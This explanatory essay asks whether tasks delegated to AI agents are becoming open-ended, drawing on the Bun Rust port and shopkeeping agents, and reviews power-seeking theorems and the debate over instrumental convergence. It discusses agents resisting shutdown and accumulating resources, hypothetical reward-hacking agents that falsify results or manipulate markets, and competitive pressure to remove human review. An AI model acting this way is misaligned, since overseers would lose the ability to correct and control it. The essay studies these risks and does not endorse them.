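# Are the tasks people delegate to AI becoming long-term and open-ended?

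## What makes a delegated task long or open-ended

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with software around it, that uses tools such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account to take many actions toward an objective set by a person or organisation. Agents now take on jobs that run for days, and a few run small businesses. The goals people give them matter to an old argument about the dangers of AI, which holds that a capable agent with almost any far-reaching goal has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The formal versions of that argument apply most strongly to goals that reach far into the future and have no point of completion. Whether people are starting to give agents such goals is a separate question from how long agents can work without a break, but evidence about one is often treated as evidence about the other.

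A delegated task can be long without being open-ended. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once over 11 days to translate 535,496 lines of code, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The task ended when the new code passed Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks, on every platform and Sumner merged it.

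The other request dates from the spring of 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had an earlier Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to the part of the instructions reproduced in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model's task was to "generate profits" by stocking products people wanted. It would fail if its balance fell below zero, but there was no condition for finishing. The shop lost money over the trial, which lasted about a month, but a profitable month would not have completed the task either. Unlike the port, where each file Claude translated left less to do, the shop would have needed just as much work after a good week of sales.

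### Four properties of a task

According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, researchers use the field's terms so loosely that another survey risks adding to the confusion. The word "long" can refer to at least four properties, each of which can vary independently of the others.

The most visible feature of a long task is how long the agent runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways to measure this, including turns, tool calls, tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), clock time, sessions and changes to the outside world. A single run can be long by one measure and short by another. In the paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Running time can also grow when the task doesn't. For example, an agent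 that fails repeatedly might take eighty operations to do a job that needs twenty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for diagnosing where agents break down, likewise treats an agent that spends 50 actions failing at one simple step as having failed a short task.

The time a skilled human would need for a task is a better guide to how demanding it is than the time the agent takes. The research organisation METR uses human time in its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose an agent spends twenty minutes filling in an expenses claim on a slow website and another twenty minutes writing a program. An employee would also need twenty minutes for the claim, but a day for the program. Both jobs end when the agent hands over the result, and only that result counts.

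How far ahead a task's outcomes matter depends on what the requester cares about, and looking further ahead doesn't necessarily take more work. One person might ask an agent to move some savings into whichever of two funds pays more interest this month, while another asks it to pick the fund that will be worth more in 2060, thirty-four years from now. The agent can carry out either request in seconds with a single transfer, and a person with a table of rates and fees could make either choice in a few minutes.

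The last property is whether the task has a completion point, a state after which continuing gains nothing. Since the port, Bun's team has continuously run a fuzzer, a program that feeds odd inputs to the code until something breaks. The fuzzer passes each bug to Claude, which proposes a fix for humans to review. By July, this had produced about 15 proposed fixes. A request to fix those 15 bugs would have a completion point, but a request to fix whatever the fuzzer finds has none, even though each fix takes as long and matters for as long in both cases.

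People easily run the last two properties together, because an objective with no end usually reaches far ahead as well. It need not. A thermostat has no completion point, yet nothing it does today is for the sake of next winter, since only the present temperature counts. An agent that repairs faults as they appear, and answers only for the state of things this minute, is in much the same position. Here is how some requests fall on all four properties:

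| Request | Agent runs for | A skilled human would need | Outcomes count until | Completion point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Bun to Rust | 11 days | About a year for three engineers (Sumner's estimate) | The merge | All tests pass |
| Pick the fund worth more in 2060 | Seconds | Minutes | 2060 | The transfer |
| Fix whatever the fuzzer finds | Short runs, repeated | Short spells, repeated | Each fix is in | None |
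| Run the office shop | About a month | A small part-time job | No date given | None |

Real requests are often vaguer than the table suggests. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put a Claude-based agent named Luna in charge of it, with $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the directive as running a retail business, which has no natural end. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, relaying The New York Times, describes it as turning the money into a profitable business. Taken literally, the second version is a goal an agent could reach and then stop, though the three-year lease suggests the business was meant to continue. The founders plan to run the experiment for the full term, so the lease may set an end date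 that the directive leaves out.

An open-ended mandate can also contain plenty of bounded work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes an extension of the company's office experiment in which Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. That agent set the shopkeeper targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Each target was bounded, but it came from an open-ended mandate to "generate profits". Anthropic also had the business open more machines in New York and London because staff there wanted them, and the same mandate covered this expansion without a new kind of objective.

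### Long-horizon tasks and long-lived settings

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as one between a long-horizon task and a long-lived setting. In a long-horizon task, the agent works toward one objective over an extended period, and the task ends when the agent resolves it. A long-lived setting spans many objectives and consists of the users, files, rules, decisions and procedures whose effects outlast any single task. Porting Bun was a long-horizon task. The office shop is closer to a long-lived setting, with its regular customers, its suppliers and its record of past prices.

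Dou and colleagues call work a lifecycle task when the agent takes charge of conditions that persist between tasks. Work that serves a single active objective is episodic in their terms, even if the agent runs for hours, keeps a memory and reuses what it has learned. Preparing one report is episodic, for example, while correcting a preference that should govern all future reports is a lifecycle task. One request can contain both, as when somebody asks for a report and adds that later ones should use the same format.

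Lifecycle tasks in this scheme are bounded, since each ends once the agent has updated the stale record or repaired the unreliable procedure. An agent could therefore serve a setting for years without ever working on a task that takes longer than an afternoon. But Dou and colleagues also want agents to watch the setting, infer needs that the user has not yet expressed, and create such tasks for themselves. No single objective fully specifies that work, so it is closer to a role than a task. Their proposal for how to build agents is not evidence that many users want such an agent.

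Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Work Agents* by asking when an agent's responsibility ends. They call this property work persistence and distinguish it from difficulty and running time. Responsibility for a long run with many dependent steps may still end when the agent submits the result, while a duty to keep a service within its operating limits may need only a short run each week but last a whole quarter. Duties with an agreed end date therefore fall between those that end on delivery and those that never end. Xu and colleagues would have the assignment state the interval and the criteria for closing or renewing it. Most human employment follows some version of this arrangement, and a standing mandate for an agent could too.

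Their other dimension, work openness, is how much the agent must discover for itself about a task's environment, such as which files matter or who has authority to approve a change. A question that requires an agent to search across the web is very open in this sense, even though the task ends as soon as the agent answers. Many papers call such tasks "open-ended", but here the term means only that an objective has no completion point.

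### Instrumental convergence and why time matters to it

The argument connecting all this to risk starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means help with a very wide range of ends. Money, allies, information and continued operation are useful whether the final goal is to cure a disease or to corner a market, so we can predict something about what a capable agent will find useful without knowing its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) traces the thesis to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and illustrates it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching machine has a reason to stay switched on, though the paper adds that this reason lasts only until the coffee arrives. An agent whose goal covers decades has the same sort of reason for that whole period.

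Time matters because gaining resources takes effort now and brings benefits later. Suppose a shopkeeping agent earns $100 a day. It could spend ten days finding cheaper suppliers, earn nothing meanwhile, and make $150 a day from then on. If only the first 20 days count, the search is a mistake because it leaves the agent with $1,500 instead of $2,000. At 30 days the two plans tie at $3,000. Over a year the search brings in $53,250 against $36,500. These cases differ only in when the counting stops, not in the agent's character. The same reasoning applies if the agent spends the ten days gaining influence over the landlord or making itself harder to replace.

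Bounded tasks can also justify some preparation. Before translating Bun's 1,448 source files, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out a guide to the port, which saved at least that much time within days. But an agent whose only objective was the port would have gained nothing from a resource that became useful only after the merge. A completion point limits which resources are worth acquiring, and it limits them more when the end is near and easy to verify.

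A longer horizon makes resources more valuable to an agent, but it doesn't settle how far the agent will go to get them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't specify how much power agents will seek. Most people pursue money, few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, so the claim that agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power needs its own argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis but proves that neither power nor any other convergent means yields a complete ranking of an agent's options. It argues that the thesis predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

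An open-ended objective also makes no difference unless the agent pursues it competently. In the first office trial, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. After four months with a directive to make money, Luna had lost $62,000 and approved every request for time off. Anthropic suspects that training its shopkeeping agent to be helpful made it act more like an obliging friend than a trader. Better models may not have these failures of skill and temperament, but for now the failures are a reason not to infer an agent's behavior from the wording of its objective alone.

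### The question and three answers to it

The forecasting question is whether, between now and 2030, the objectives that people and organisations give to AI agents will shift toward ones whose outcomes matter years ahead and that have no completion point. An increase in running time, or in the time a task would take a human, would not by itself count as such a shift. The shift could show up as a larger share of all requests, or as more money and authority attached to a few. These two measures may well diverge, since one agent with a lease and a credit card could matter more than many code fixes. The question is about what people ask for, which may differ from any goals an agent has picked up in training.

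One view is that people will assign longer and more open-ended objectives as agents become able to handle them, because an agent that doesn't need new instructions is more valuable to its owner. Another is that long work will stay divided into bounded tasks, each ending with a deliverable and a check, however capable agents become. A third is that the wording of requests matters less than it seems, because training agents to succeed at long tasks could itself give them long-term goals, which they would then bring to short tasks as well.

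## What the power-seeking results assume about time

Which of these answers is right matters for safety only if how far an objective reaches changes what a capable agent has reason to do. The shopkeeper who looks for cheaper suppliers suggests that it does, but one example can't show how general the effect is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved the results that most later theorems build on. Some of these results hold even for an agent that barely looks past its next step, but the one that applies most widely to shutdown holds only for an agent that gives the far future as much weight as the present.

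### States, rewards and discounting

The proofs concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents through rewards. The model has a finite set of states. At each step the agent is in one state and picks an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent collects the number for whichever state it is in. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The agent has full information about its current state and the effects of its actions, and it plans perfectly, so it has nothing to learn.

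The power-seeking results account for time with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ at 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing, while with γ at 0.999 it keeps about 90 percent of its value. The weights on all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, about 10 at 0.9 and about 1,000 at 0.999.

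The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts. A step could be a keystroke or a year, so a discount factor of 0.99 could mean a horizon of under a minute or of a century. The agent also collects reward forever, so a task that ends has to be represented as a terminal state that the agent never leaves and whose reward it collects at every later step.

Power, in this setting, is the average ability to achieve many different goals from a given state. Let V*(s, γ) stand for the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from state s. Turner and colleagues average this over a range of reward functions and adjust it (their Definition 5.2):

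Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

A small example from the paper shows that the same position can give an agent less power when it looks further ahead. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so its power is 1/2 at every γ. An agent that can either stay where it is or move next door and settle there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random numbers. If the agent can stay or visit the state next door, but must come straight back from each visit, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is close to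 0, this is about 2/3, the same as for the agent that can settle next door, because only the next step counts and both agents can choose where to be on it. As γ approaches 1, it falls to 7/12, because the forced returns count as well.

### Results that hold at every discount factor

The theorems describe what most reward functions favour, in a technical sense of "most". Shuffling a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions agree with the inequality as disagree.

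In this sense, their Proposition 6.6 shows that states with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions. Proposition 6.9 extends this to actions, showing that keeping options open tends to increase power and also tends to be optimal. Both hold for every value of γ from 0 to 1, so they also apply to agents with short horizons. At γ = 0 the tendency may be only a tie, because the agent compares only the rewards one step away. At any value strictly between 0 and 1, the tendency favors the wider choice, rather than only tying, if that choice includes an extra option that would be the single best one for some reward function.

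This generality requires a demanding condition on the environment. The futures open to the agent after one action must contain a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other, meaning that some swap of state names turns every course of action available after the second into one available after the first. The timing must also match, because a discounting agent cares when it reaches each state. If the equivalent state after the first action is one step further away, the condition fails, even if a thousand extra states lie beyond it. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

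### Results for agents that don't discount

The condition is easier to meet when γ reaches 1 and the agent judges a policy by its average reward over unlimited time. The first million steps then make no difference to the average, which depends only on where the agent settles, either in a single state or in a cycle of states that it repeats forever. The relabelling has to match only the states and cycles where the agent can settle, so many more environments qualify.

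Proposition 6.12 shows that, at γ = 1, access to more places to settle tends to mean more power, and Theorem 6.13 shows that optimal agents tend to end up in the larger of two comparable sets of these places. Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent could stay forever, and shows that for most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is at least as good. An agent that does best by ending up elsewhere can still pass through an ordinary resting spot, such as the middle of a room, but it must avoid a terminal state altogether because it could never leave. Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state.

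If an agent can settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown, then of all the ways to assign 1,000 different rewards to those states, one in a thousand gives shutdown the highest reward. The same is true of every other state, including one in which the agent has finished its task and stopped, so the result has little to do with shutdown itself. Someone who writes a bounded task deliberately chooses one of the few reward functions that give the highest reward to being finished.

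The paper leaves open how close to 1 the discount factor must be. Power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1 (Lemma 5.3), so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the matching claim about which actions are optimal to future work. The discount factor limits how far away an alternative to shutdown can be and still be a reason to stay on. For example, suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a better state where the agent can remain gives 1 per step, with no reward on the way there. Going to the better state is worthwhile if it is at most 6 steps away when γ is 0.9, 68 steps when γ is 0.99 and 692 steps when γ is 0.999.

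After resisting shutdown, the behaviour that worries people most is gathering resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. They also say they do not yet formally understand when gaining power in their sense takes power away from others.

Gaining power isn't always the best policy, even in the paper's own model. Suppose a driver who looks far ahead is on a one-way street with ten parking spaces, each with its own reward. Staying in the first space keeps all ten options open, while driving on gives one up for good. But in nine out of ten orderings of the rewards, the best space is further along, so driving on is usually optimal. The paper's appendix contains a similar counterexample, in which the step toward the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

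### How much preparation an objective justifies

Neither set of theorems shows how much an agent gains from investing in its own abilities, or how that depends on the objective. An invented example, not taken from these papers, illustrates how the gain can depend on the objective. An agent starts out producing one unit of work per step. It can instead spend any step preparing, which permanently raises its speed by 0.05 units per step.

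Suppose the agent must finish a fixed job of n units as soon as possible. If it prepares for p steps, the whole job takes p + n/(1 + 0.05p) steps, which is smallest when p = (√(0.05n) − 1)/0.05. For a job of 20 units or fewer, the agent should start work at once. For a job of 100 units, it should prepare for about 25 steps, which cuts the total time from 100 steps to about 69. For a job of 1,000 units, it should prepare for about 121 steps, which cuts the total from 1,000 to about 263.

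Suppose instead that the agent has T steps and more output is always better. If it prepares for p steps, it produces (T − p)(1 + 0.05p) units, which is largest when p = T/2 − 10. With 100 steps, it should prepare for 40. With 1,000, it should prepare for 490, which makes it more than 25 times as fast as at the start, compared with 7 times for the agent with the 1,000-unit job.

An objective with no end date needs a discount factor γ to keep the sum finite. The best amount of preparation is about 20 steps less than 1/(1 − γ), the rough horizon defined earlier. In the table, "size" means the units of work for the fixed job, the number of steps for the window, and this rough horizon for the objective with no end date.

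| Size | Finish a fixed job soonest | Produce the most within a window | Produce forever, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 steps of preparation | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 80 (γ = 0.99) |
| 1,000 | 121 | 490 | 980 (γ = 0.999) |
| 10,000 | 427 | 4,990 | 9,980 (γ = 0.9999) |

For large sizes, preparation grows with the square root of a bounded job but in direct proportion to an open-ended window.

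The size of a job is different from the time it takes. The agent with the 1,000-unit job spends 121 of its 263 steps preparing, and an agent trying to produce as much as possible in 263 steps would prepare for just as long. Timing only the run would therefore show no difference between them. A difference appears when we measure a job by how long an unprepared worker would need, which is close to what METR does with human time. A 1,000-step job by that measure justifies about a quarter of the preparation that a 1,000-step window for producing as much as possible does.

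The result also depends partly on the phrase "as soon as possible", which gives the agent with the bounded job a quantity to optimise. If the same 1,000 units were due within 600 steps, 15 steps of preparation would be enough, and the agent would gain nothing by preparing more. Many requests probably have a deadline like this and no reward for finishing early.

All of this preparation may be acceptable. Sumner's three hours on a guide to the Bun port were preparation, and a shop owner might be happy to see an agent spend the first weeks of a lease comparing suppliers. The calculation shows an incentive to prepare and doesn't predict misconduct. Misconduct would require something more, such as a way to gain speed that the owner would forbid, like using another department's budget. A longer window would then increase the agent's gain from breaking the rule. The example also assumes that preparation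 can keep increasing the agent's speed indefinitely. If the agent's speed could only double, no objective in the table would justify more than 20 steps of preparation.

### From most goals to actual agents

Unlike the preparation example, which starts from a known objective, the theorems assume the objective is unknown, and people disagree about how much can be predicted from them. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) drew strong conclusions from them, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He inferred that such an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours.

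The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that kind of inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He covers in detail only the results that hold at every γ, so whether a long horizon would weaken his objections is a separate question.

Thorstad calls one problem with the power-seeking arguments premise shifting. An argument for catastrophe needs to show that agents will set out to take power from humanity, but the theorems mostly concern resistance to shutdown. If an agent already wanted to disempower people, its resistance would help explain why they couldn't easily stop it, but not why it wanted to disempower them. Showing that agents seek power in the formal sense, meaning the ability to achieve their goals, isn't enough either, because an agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more of that ability. Drawing on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds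 that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

A long horizon answers part of this. The preparation example shows how a longer-term objective can justify gathering far more resources, which is roughly what Turner and colleagues conjectured. But the example has only one agent, so it can't show that the agent's gain is anyone's loss. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that the others would accept whatever toppings they suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly a contest once agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the formal treatment to others.

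Thorstad's objection about threat durability is that designers might easily remove the danger the theorems describe. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either designers have an easy way to retire almost any agent, or a sophisticated agent would realise that all these states amount to shutdown and treat them alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

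A longer horizon doesn't fix the counting argument. At γ = 1, the results depend on how many places the agent can settle in, and designers can add as many harmless ones as they like. But the agent in the preparation example wouldn't settle in Dreamland, because its objective is output and counting sheep produces none. When we know that an objective is open-ended and that resources help with it, we don't need to count possible goals.

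Thorstad's objection, which he calls motivational inertness, seems the hardest to meet. An agent acts on the values it has, so we can learn little about its behaviour from shuffled versions of those values. A defender of the theorems could reply that a harmless agent was lucky, since slightly different training might have given it one of the shuffled versions. Thorstad asks us to imagine a person who puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of possible shuffles, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to have become a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some shuffles may be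 more likely than others.

A developer who wants an agent to stop at step 436 of a million can reward it for doing so, no matter how many other reward functions would keep it going. The power-seeking theorems don't show how often developers or users will ask for tasks that end.

### What holds for an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney objects that earlier theorems apply only to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and he removes some of the assumptions about time. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events until they reach an outcome, and they care only about the outcome. There is no discounting, so a delay doesn't in itself make an outcome worse. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its preferences at random, with no bias toward any outcome, no possible preferences ruled out, and no chance of complete indifference.

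At any point in the tree, the agent has access to a set of lotteries, meaning assignments of probabilities to outcomes. More power means a wider set, and Tarsney proves four results about what "wider" has to mean for the random agent to prefer it:

| What option A gives the agent, compared with option B | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in B, and others besides | A is more likely than B |
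| Every lottery in B, with room around each one to shift the odds in any direction | A almost certainly |
| A relabelled copy of the lotteries in B, and others besides | A is at least as likely as B |
| A relabelled copy, with room around each lottery to shift the odds in any direction | A is more likely than B |

Money or computing power might provide the room described in the second row, since they can help with almost any goal. An agent with such a choice will accept a bad outcome's risk, if it is small enough, to get option A. Staying alive also fits the table, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. But survival has this value only while choices remain, so an agent whose tree ends with its next move has no later choices to protect.

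Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they seldom look like the rows of the table. The case behind his Proposition 5 shows why no measure of power can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Under the first option, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an even chance of the other two. Under the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees it a good result instead of an 80 percent chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 60 percent chance instead of 50. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

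These gaps matter less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would help with almost every goal. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from the thesis about agents in a crowded world, where none can hope for that much power and seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives. The time horizon of an agent's objective plausibly affects which situation it is in, because gaining great power would take time. An agent with a standing mandate might have that time, but one whose objective ends on Friday would not. This is an inference from Tarsney's results, not his own argument, and it applies only if the agent has a realistic chance of gaining such power.

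### Training processes that can aim at many goals

Thorstad's complaint about shuffled values concerns individual agents. One reply is to look at the process that produces them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They ask only whether a decision-making procedure is retargetable, meaning that somebody can redirect it by changing its settings. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a cherry, an apple or a ghost that kills him. Any settings that send him to the ghost can be changed to send him to a fruit instead.

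Formally, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed swap of its settings turns every case in which it favours the first set into one in which it favours the second. When n such swaps always give different results, Theorem 3.6 shows that, in every family of shuffled settings, those favouring the second set outnumber those favouring the first by at least n to one. If Pac-Man maximises a utility function that ranks the ghost highest, exchanging the ghost's score with the cherry's or the apple's makes him survive, so at least two settings favour fruit for every one that favours death. The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. One that reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only on a 1 is also retargetable, with five settings that avoid the ghost and one that doesn't. A procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable,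 so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The paper's longer example shows why it matters whether an algorithm can handle long sequences of actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to survive a series of traps to leave the first room, and rewards are rare. One learning algorithm, DQN, can't find its way out, so no choice of reward will make it explore other rooms. A better algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away. If its training rewards a key in the first room more than the sword, it stays in that room, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable in general, because they can carry out a wider range of plans.

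The objective in this example is bounded. The reward depends only on what is on the screen at the end of the run, which is step 1,000 in the main analysis. Most reward functions still favour leaving the first room, because far more final screens are possible outside it. So the tendency can arise without an open-ended objective, but it does require a long enough run and an agent skilled enough to reach the extra options in that time.

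Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that training an agent to complete a task was not dangerous at the time, because agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. This is less reassuring now that agents can work for days. The paper also lists cases where its results don't apply or are no cause for concern. An aligned agent might protect itself for good reasons. For example, a robot mapmaker should avoid getting switched off by accident. A procedure may not be retargetable, or people may be able to redirect only its immediate actions and not the outcomes it aims for.

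Retargetability only partly answers Thorstad. It explains why a method that can produce useful agents for many purposes can also produce agents that gather power for many purposes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give an advanced agent different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Even if they are right, the theorem counts every shuffled setting equally, and developers don't choose settings at random.

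For agents built on language models, much of the redirecting happens after training, in the instructions. The same family of models ported Bun and ran a shop, and the difference was mostly in the request. The relevant mixture of objectives is therefore the one people and companies ask for. That depends on demand, which Joe Carlsmith's case for existential risk from power-seeking AI also relies on. If nearly all requests are for finished pieces of work, it matters little that most possible objectives have no such ending. If a growing share ask an agent to keep making money, the preparation example becomes a better guide than the count of possible goals.

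Turner has become less confident in the optimality results. A critic argued online that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, since an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner defended his approach by comparing it to a physicist's simplified model. He later added that the critic had been right and that failing to listen had been a serious error, which made his work much less useful than it could have been. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli already gives a related warning that rewards shape a network during training, but the resulting agent need not be trying to maximise reward.

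He still thinks the theorems are interesting as results about goals that an agent represents internally and plans toward, but not as results about the best possible policy for a training reward. On that reading, the horizon that matters is that of the agent's own goal, and neither the discount factor used in training nor the wording of a request determines it.

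## The view that people will assign longer and more open objectives

People and organisations have plans that run for decades, so if agents become able to carry out such plans, somebody will probably ask them to. Joe Carlsmith makes this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, while considering whether developers could make agents safer by giving them only short-term goals, a property he calls myopia. He thinks myopia might well help, because a myopic agent has less reason to gather resources, is more likely to give up control of something once it has finished with it, and has less to gain from behaving well for months just to get deployed.

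Carlsmith doubts that buyers would be satisfied with agents that have only short-term objectives. "Humans (and human institutions) have long-term objectives," he writes, and he expects them to want to automate long-term tasks such as running factories and companies, managing scientific experiments and pursuing political outcomes. He qualifies the point with "plausibly" and offers no data on demand, which is understandable because very few agents were available in 2021.

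His list includes both work that ends and work that doesn't. Running a factory or a company has no completion point, and neither does keeping a party in office. An experiment ends with a result, even if it takes ten years, and an election campaign ends on a known date. Demand for all of these could grow without much growth in objectives that have no end.

The same mixture appears in a blunter version of the argument, which Carlsmith quotes from the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen thinks people and markets really want autonomous agents, and that everything else is a substitute. In his view, nobody wants excellent advice about which stock to buy, because they want "a money pump spitting cash at us". Running a money pump has no end point, but his other examples do, such as finding a particular photo or arriving somewhere without driving. Users with those goals want an agent that needs no supervision,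 and they would be happy for it to stop when it was done.

### How competition could remove human checkpoints

Carlsmith describes how people could also pursue long-term plans with agents that have only short-term goals. To automate a chief executive's strategic planning, a company could connect several narrower systems. One would predict how a plan affects long-term earnings, another would propose plans that score well, another would predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another would divide the chosen plan into tasks. The combination would be trying to raise long-term earnings, although none of the individual systems would. People could do some of the steps themselves, including oversight.

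Carlsmith suspects that people would not keep those steps for long, because each human step holds up the rest of the work more as the systems get faster. Suppose, for example, that an agent takes eight hours to do a piece of work and a person takes an hour to review it. Dropping the review would raise output by an eighth. If the agent needed only one hour, dropping the review would double output, and if it needed only six minutes, dropping the review would multiply output by eleven. The temptation to skip the review grows even though each review is as useful as before. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude now produces so much of the company's code, according to its June 2026 publication *When AI builds itself*.

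However, a company can save nearly as much time by reviewing less often. If the six-minute agent works for eight hours between reviews, it completes 80 pieces of work. If one person can check all 80 in an hour, review takes up only a ninth of the total time. That checking speed may not be realistic, but giving the agent a bigger task with one check at the end is an obvious response to slow reviewers. Competition would therefore push first toward longer tasks that still have a defined end. It would favour objectives with no end only where deciding what to do next had become the slow step.

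Carlsmith is cautious about his own argument. He calls the record of predictions that AI will need the same abilities as humans to do a task "quite poor". People might once have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of its surroundings, but the cars of 2021 had little. He also says it would comfort him considerably if agents that plan strategically turned out to be no more useful than other systems. Similarly, the executives who run companies today have long-term goals, but an AI may not need such goals to do their work.

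Developers could also set open-ended objectives through the rewards they use in training. Ngo and colleagues give hypothetical examples to show how an agent might exploit a flawed reward. An agent rewarded for making money on the stock market might manipulate the market illegally, one rewarded for novel scientific findings might falsify results, and one rewarded for developing widely used software might make it addictive. None of these objectives has a natural end, because more profit, findings or users would always earn more reward. Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that apply far more broadly than their training tasks, and they argue that broad goals in conflict with human ones would lead to unwanted power-seeking. Their claim is about what agents learn, so it isn't evidence about whether customers will ask for open-ended work, but it suggests that the objectives developers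 train for could matter as much as the requests users type.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long horizons. Such a ban would be pointless if nobody wanted these agents. If Carlsmith is right about demand, it would keep factory owners and companies from buying some of the systems they most want.

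### What developers say they are building

Developers' stated aims are useful evidence about where delegation is heading, because buyers can delegate only to agents that somebody makes. The clearest aims concern AI research, where developers use their own agents. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted intern-level research systems by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an intern-level system. Anthropic gave a forecast for 2027 in June, and in September it published a measure of how much of its research Claude "leads". The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions behind it.

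| Aim or measure | The work | Who chooses the objective | Completion point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern, reached by September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks, some worth a few days of skilled work | People | Yes |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, due by March 2028 | Furthering progress on deep learning and alignment | Not specified, beyond human supervision | None stated |
| Anthropic's forecast for 2027 | Tasks that take a person weeks | Not part of the forecast | Yes, in the tests behind it |
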